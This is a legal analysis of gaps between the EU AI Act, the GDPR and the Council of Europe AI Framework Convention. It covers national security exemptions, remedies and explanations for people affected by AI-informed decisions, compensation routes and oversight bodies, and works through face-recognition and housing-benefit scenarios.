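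Some possible uses of AI may fall outside the high-risk rules. Statewatch's *Cop out security exemptions in the artificial intelligence act* lists ideas from studies for EU institutions, such as using AI to assign asylum seekers to detention centres. Statewatch knew of no authority that did this. The Act's high-risk list covers tools that assess migrants' risks or help to examine asylum applications, but assigning people to detention centres does not clearly fit either category. The Convention would cover this use because a public authority would be responsible for it, so the EU would need another rule to protect the people concerned.

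The Act's legal basis creates a less familiar weakness. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the restrictions on police use of remote biometric identification rest on the EU's power over data protection. Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from EU rules on police cooperation, and recitals 40 and 41 of the Act record that these restrictions do not bind Denmark and bind Ireland only in part. Yet the EU has declared that the Convention will apply wherever the EU treaties do, which includes both countries. Danish or Irish law could provide equivalent safeguards, but the EU has chosen not to rely on national law. This leaves a possible shortfall, which data protection rules for police partly fill.

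### Who answers under the treaty

No EU member state has signed the Convention, and the EU is to become a party without them, but the member states run the intelligence services. In recital 4 of its Decision, the Council of the European Union says that the Commission "should refrain from discussing or taking any position" on national security activities in the Conference of the Parties. This arrangement may appear to leave nobody answerable for those activities.

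The EU became answerable to the other parties for everything within the treaty's scope when it ratified alone, including how a Polish police force uses AI. It is also answerable for its own agencies, such as Europol, because the Explanatory Report counts supranational bodies as public authorities.

For national security, the conclusion is largely right, but the treaty requires only that the activities respect human rights law and democratic institutions. It is unclear whether a party loses the exemption when its security services violate human rights, or whether this condition is only a reminder of duties that exist anyway. The Council's recital does not mention the condition and describes the activities as "excluded from the scope", although Article 3(2) only frees parties from having to apply the treaty to them. Article 3(2)'s wording also fits the EU badly, because it refers to a party's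 own national security interests and the EU has no responsibility for national security.

If Norway and Canada joined the Convention and learned that a German intelligence service was using AI to profile journalists unlawfully, they could not hold Germany to account under the treaty. EU law would oblige Germany to respect the Convention, but Germany would owe that duty to the EU, not to the other parties. Its representative would attend the Conference as part of the EU's delegation, led by a Commission that the Council has told not to discuss such activities. The journalists could still take Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. Norway could too, because members of the Council of Europe can bring cases there against each other, but Canada is not a member. The other parties would mainly lose a place to ask questions, since the Conference can only make non-binding recommendations.

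The silence matters more when a government calls ordinary surveillance national security. If it monitors peaceful protesters under that label, the treaty applies only if the label is wrong, and recital 4 discourages the Commission from discussing the point. Regular reports will not help much either because, as Ævarsdóttir noted, the reporting duty does not extend to the national security exemption. Other parties may still raise the matter, and the EU's Court of Justice can decide the limits of national security under EU law. If the EU fails to get its 27 votes and the member states join as well, Germany could be asked to answer for itself.

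### A face-recognition system that changes hands

If an intelligence service buys a face-recognition system and uses it only to identify foreign agents at airports, the AI Act does not apply, and the state is not required to apply the Framework Convention. The service must still comply with the European Convention on Human Rights, and the GDPR may apply to a company that collected the face images in the system's database.

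A year later, the police borrow the system to find a burglar in recorded footage from a tram. The treaty applies because their purpose is ordinary law enforcement. The Act also applies, because recital 24 covers security systems later used for policing, even temporarily, and makes the new user responsible for compliance. Complying may be difficult, since the supplier had no duty under the Act to document the training data or test the system for bias, and the intelligence service may not want to share what it knows. Until the high-risk duties begin, the police have to follow little more than the Act's bans and the data protection directive for police.

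If the police connected the same system to live cameras to look for the burglar, they would break the law, because burglary is not one of the crimes for which the Act allows this. They could use it to prevent a terrorist attack if they had authorisation and met the other safeguards. Here EU law may protect people better than the Convention, since a party to the Convention can treat a terrorist threat as a matter of national security and not apply the treaty.

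The case becomes harder if the police do not use the system themselves but send the tram footage to the intelligence service, which runs the search and sends back a name. The purpose is still to catch a burglar, so the search is not "exclusively" for national security and both texts should apply. But the police file may mention only a tip from a confidential source. The market surveillance authority would then have no reason to investigate, and the suspect would not know there was a match to challenge. EU law gives defendants access to the evidence against them, but a court can withhold material if disclosing it would seriously harm national security.

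## Remedies for people harmed by AI decisions

A suspect who never hears about a face match cannot challenge it. People who lose a job, a loan or a benefit have the same problem if nobody tells them that software played a part. Articles 14 and 15 of the Convention respond with six demands on each party:

1. accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI;
2. documented information about systems that may "significantly affect" human rights, available to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected;
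3. enough of that information to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed" and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself;
4. an effective possibility to complain to a competent authority;
5. effective procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects human rights;
6. notice, where the context calls for it, that one is dealing with a machine.

The words "significantly" and "substantially" limit the Convention's requirements on information and safeguards, but not the right to complain. Under paragraphs 101 and 102 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, each party decides what these words mean, consistent with its human rights obligations. A risk score that marks a file for refusal substantially informs the decision, while a spelling checker used on the refusal letter does not. The EU could decide either way on cases in between, such as a score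 that an official reads alongside ten other documents.

Article 14(1) of the Framework Convention requires remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by" a party's international obligations. The EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights, so on a literal reading Article 14(1) requires little of the EU. It would be awkward for the EU to argue this, because its own Charter guarantees an effective remedy before a court.

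### Are existing remedies enough?

Defenders of EU law can point out that the Convention creates no new human rights and that, under paragraphs 94 and 95 of the Explanatory Report, parties are to apply their existing frameworks to AI. The EU's legislators took a similar view in the recital on the European Commission's *Recital 170* page, writing that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" for people whose rights AI harms.

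This answer is good on remedies in general, since courts, appeal bodies and ombudsmen existed long before AI. It is weaker on information, because paragraph 99 calls for "specific measures" to document information and make it available, and paragraph 101 refers to "specific new obligations" in Article 14. A party with excellent courts can therefore still fall short of Article 14 if people cannot find out what to challenge.

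The recital also relies on national law, although the Council of the European Union decided to implement the Convention exclusively through EU law. The EU can reply that national courts are part of the EU system because its treaties oblige member states to provide effective remedies wherever EU law applies. But that obligation does not cover purely national disputes, such as one over a city's decision that no EU rule governs.

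### What the AI Act offers

The Commission's original proposal for the Act gave affected people no rights or remedies of their own (AlgoSoc, *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation*, 2024). The final text has four provisions that help them.

Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule already applies, and its exception for some law enforcement systems is much like the one the Convention's drafters had in mind. EU law therefore meets the Convention's notice requirement.

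Article 26(11), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers of listed high-risk systems that make or help make decisions about people to inform those people. This rule is broader than the Convention's "substantially informed" standard because any assistance counts. However, it sets no time for the notice and, like the other high-risk duties, does not apply until December 2027.

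People can also ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out the conditions:

- the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure;
- the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person;
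- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights;
- no other EU law already provides the same right, and no lawful exception applies.

The third condition is generous because it depends on the person's own view. But the Act gives deployers no deadline for answering and sets no EU-wide fine for a city that ignores the request.

It is unclear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies. In the amended Act published by Osborne Clarke, Article 86 keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk start on 2 December 2027. An applicant could argue that the right applies because Annex III already lists the system. A deployer could answer that no listed system is legally "high-risk" until the classification rules apply. The deployer's argument seems more likely to succeed, because Article 86 requires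 a system to be both listed and high-risk.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that companies and associations can complain too. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, the authority must take complaints "into account" in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures. The Act does not require it to decide the case, reply by a deadline or tell the complainant the result. The Act also does not let the complainant sue an authority that does nothing, though national law may.

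The GDPR has much stricter rules on handling complaints than the AI Act. A data protection authority must inform the complainant of the progress or outcome of a complaint within three months, and the complainant can go to court if it doesn't. National courts can also fully review the authority's decision. The Omnibus added a deadline to the AI Act, but only for requests from authorities. If an authority asks the Commission's AI Office to look into a system, the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

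Even a diligent market surveillance authority can only correct or withdraw the system, not overturn a refusal or pay a benefit. Under paragraph 98 of the Explanatory Report, an effective remedy must be able to remedy the situation directly, so a complaint under Article 85 of the AI Act at best meets the Convention's requirement for a complaint channel.

*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, treats explanation and complaint as two steps of one process. A person should first learn enough to recognise a breach, such as missing human oversight or biased data, and then take it to the authority. BEUC wants official guidelines to say this, and to require deployers who think they owe no explanation to give their reasons within a short period. Guidelines could settle what counts as a meaningful explanation, but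 giving complainants a right to an answer would take legislation.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

For now, the GDPR provides most of the remedies. It restricts solely automated decisions and entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Organisations long avoided these rules by having an employee approve the computer's result.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had led a bank to refuse a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning should apply to a vendor's risk score that officials almost always follow.

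In February 2025 the Court decided what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked why, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets. BEUC reports that the Court required an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A mathematical formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may help. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

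The GDPR still leaves a gap where a person really makes the decision. Suppose an official gives an AI score serious weight but also reads the file, phones the applicant and sometimes departs from the score. The Convention covers this decision if the score substantially informed it. The GDPR lets the applicant see the score, because it is personal data, but does not clearly entitle the applicant to know how the system produced it, and the score alone gives the applicant little to dispute.

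Article 86 of the AI Act will close this gap for listed systems but not for unlisted ones, such as the permit-scoring tools discussed earlier. The remaining gap is probably the clearest shortfall on remedies, although the EU could formally narrow it by using its discretion over how to interpret "substantially informed".

Data protection law may also weaken. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, separately from the Omnibus on AI. One change would confirm that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. Another would let organisations refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. People often want an explanation to challenge a decision, so a broad reading of this exception would undermine the right that the Court has just strengthened.

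### Compensation and collective claims

The AI Act contains no right to compensation. Victims have to look elsewhere:

| Law | Who can claim, and for what | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Anyone whom a breach has harmed, including through distress | The person must prove actual damage |
| Equality directives | Victims of discrimination on covered grounds | Coverage differs by ground and field |
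| New Product Liability Directive | People who suffer injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage or loss of private data because of defective software | Discrimination and purely financial loss do not count |
| Directive on representative actions | Consumer bodies acting against traders, including for breaches of the AI Act | It does not cover a city acting as a public authority |

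The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces the 1985 directive, which the Council's Decision still cites. The new directive treats software as a product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These changes will help someone injured by a faulty medical AI, but not someone wrongly rejected by a hiring tool.

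The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, could have helped in that second case. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and made it easier to prove that a fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal is a loss for victims, but it does not by itself mean that EU law falls short of the Convention, which leaves parties free to choose their remedies. Member states must also compensate people harmed when the state commits a sufficiently serious breach of an EU rule that gives individuals rights. A public body's refusal to give an explanation under Article 86 could be such a breach.

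Under equality law, once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none. Those facts can be hard to find. In the *Meister* case of 2012, the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer. An applicant rejected by software faces the same obstacle, and usually cannot see how the software treated other applicants.

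### A city refuses a benefit

Suppose a city uses AI to check housing benefit applications. The system flags one applicant as likely to have given false information, and an official refuses the claim in a letter that mentions only "inconsistent details". The system counts as high-risk because Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that evaluate eligibility for essential benefits.

| What the applicant wants | In December 2026 | With a new system from December 2027 |
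|---|---|---|
| To know whether AI was involved | The city must disclose solely automated decisions. For the rest, the applicant can request their data under the GDPR, normally with an answer within one month. | The city must also give notice under the AI Act, at no fixed time. |
| To know why the flag appeared | The city must explain the logic if the decision was in effect automated (GDPR, one month). | The city must also explain if an official relied on the flag (AI Act, no deadline). |
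| To learn about the system | No general EU register exists for this. | The public EU database shows the city's registration and a summary of its impact assessment. |
| A new decision | The applicant can appeal under national law. | The same |
| An outside investigation | The data protection authority must report within three months. An equality body can help if ethnic origin may have played a part. | The market surveillance authority can also check the high-risk duties, with no deadline for a reply. |

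The applicant should appeal without waiting for an explanation of the decision, because it could arrive after the deadline for objecting. In the Netherlands, for example, people have six weeks to object to an official decision, while the GDPR gives the city one month to answer a request for an explanation and allows two more if the request is complex.

The next step is to find out what the official did. If officials accept nearly every flag, the applicant can rely on the SCHUFA ruling and demand an explanation that meets the Dun & Bradstreet standard. The city might have to say, for instance, that three changes of address within a year triggered the flag and that one would not have. Where national law authorises automated decisions, it must also provide suitable safeguards, which should include human review. If the official investigated the case independently, the applicant gets the data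 and any reasons national law requires.

If the transitional rule for existing systems covers the city's software, the applicant may have to wait until August 2030 for a notice or an explanation under the Act. Even under the new rules, deployers need to keep a system's logs for only six months unless other law requires longer. The best evidence of what the system did could therefore be deleted before a slow appeal ends.

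A complaint about the system may also go to two places. If a company built it on its own general-purpose AI model, the AI Office supervises the company and the national authority supervises the city. The AI Office has a complaint form, but PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that people cannot use it for breaches of national law or other EU laws. The Office can pass complaints to a national authority.

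Existing human rights law can help people harmed by AI decisions. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to flag possible benefit fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. But civil-society groups and a trade union led that case, and the government had no duty to tell people that the system had flagged them. The case shows why the Convention calls for people to have information as well as access to courts.

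### Harms outside data protection and equality law

Some AI decisions harm people without using data about them. A city might use AI to decide which bus routes to cut, working only from passenger totals and costs. If a poor district loses its only evening service, the residents cannot use the GDPR. Article 86 does not apply either, because Annex III does not list such systems, and EU equality law does not cover poverty.

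The residents would have a better case if most of them belonged to an ethnic minority. The *CHEZ* ruling of 2015 concerned a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, where an electricity company had placed meters out of reach. The Court of Justice held that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could also complain of discrimination. EU equality law can therefore protect a whole neighbourhood, but only if the claimant can connect the treatment to a ground the law covers, such as ethnic origin.

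In most cases, neither the AI Act nor the Convention guarantees the other residents a remedy. Article 14 of the Convention requires remedies for violations of human rights, and losing a bus service is rarely such a violation. EU law could fall short of the Convention if the decision seriously affected a protected right, for example by closing the only accessible route to a school for disabled children. National courts might provide a remedy in that case, but the EU could not easily point to an EU rule that does.

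### Who checks the systems?

Article 26 of the Convention requires mechanisms to oversee compliance with the treaty. They must be independent and impartial, with the powers, expertise and resources they need. According to the Explanatory Report, units inside government bodies can qualify if they have enough distance from those they supervise.

Article 70 of the AI Act describes independence in almost the same words as the Convention. For policing, migration and justice, member states must choose their data protection authority or a body with similar guarantees. They have more freedom for welfare systems and could choose a body attached to a ministry. The Convention permits this as long as the body can act without instructions.

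The authorities' powers are also adequate. They can inspect a provider's documents and training data, obtain source code if other checks fail, and order a company to correct or withdraw a system within 15 working days. The AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies it supervises.

Resources are the weak point. Member states had to set up their authorities by 2 August 2025, but many were late. Governments must report to the Commission every two years on the authorities' money and staff, but the Act does not require anyone to publish the reports. Under a recital in the Act, the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent experts, subject to the EU's budget procedure. The Convention requires parties to ensure that overseers have the resources they need, so a member state without a working authority would put the EU in breach even if the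 Act itself is well drafted.

Each authority also oversees only its own law, which leaves gaps in coverage. Data protection authorities deal with personal data, equality bodies with discrimination, and market surveillance authorities with the AI Act. No authority is responsible for checking the bus-route software against the Convention as a whole. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency gives advice and publishes research but does not decide individual complaints.

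Equality bodies may be best placed to help individuals. Two EU directives, which member states had to implement by June 2026, require these bodies to be independent and to have enough resources. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, they can obtain documents about listed high-risk systems and ask for technical tests. Since the Omnibus, they have to request the documents through the market surveillance authority, so their access depends on how quickly that authority acts.

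Equality bodies also need to know what to look for. In September 2026 the Council of Europe published a step-by-step method for identifying the algorithm in a case, gathering information about it, testing for discrimination and finding a remedy. The method came out of a two-year project, co-funded by the EU, with equality bodies from Belgium, Finland and Portugal (Council of Europe, *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?*, 2026). An equality body that applied it to the housing-benefit system today would depend largely on what the city chose to keep and what national law allowed the equality body to demand, because the vendor does not yet have to produce the documents that the AI Act will require.
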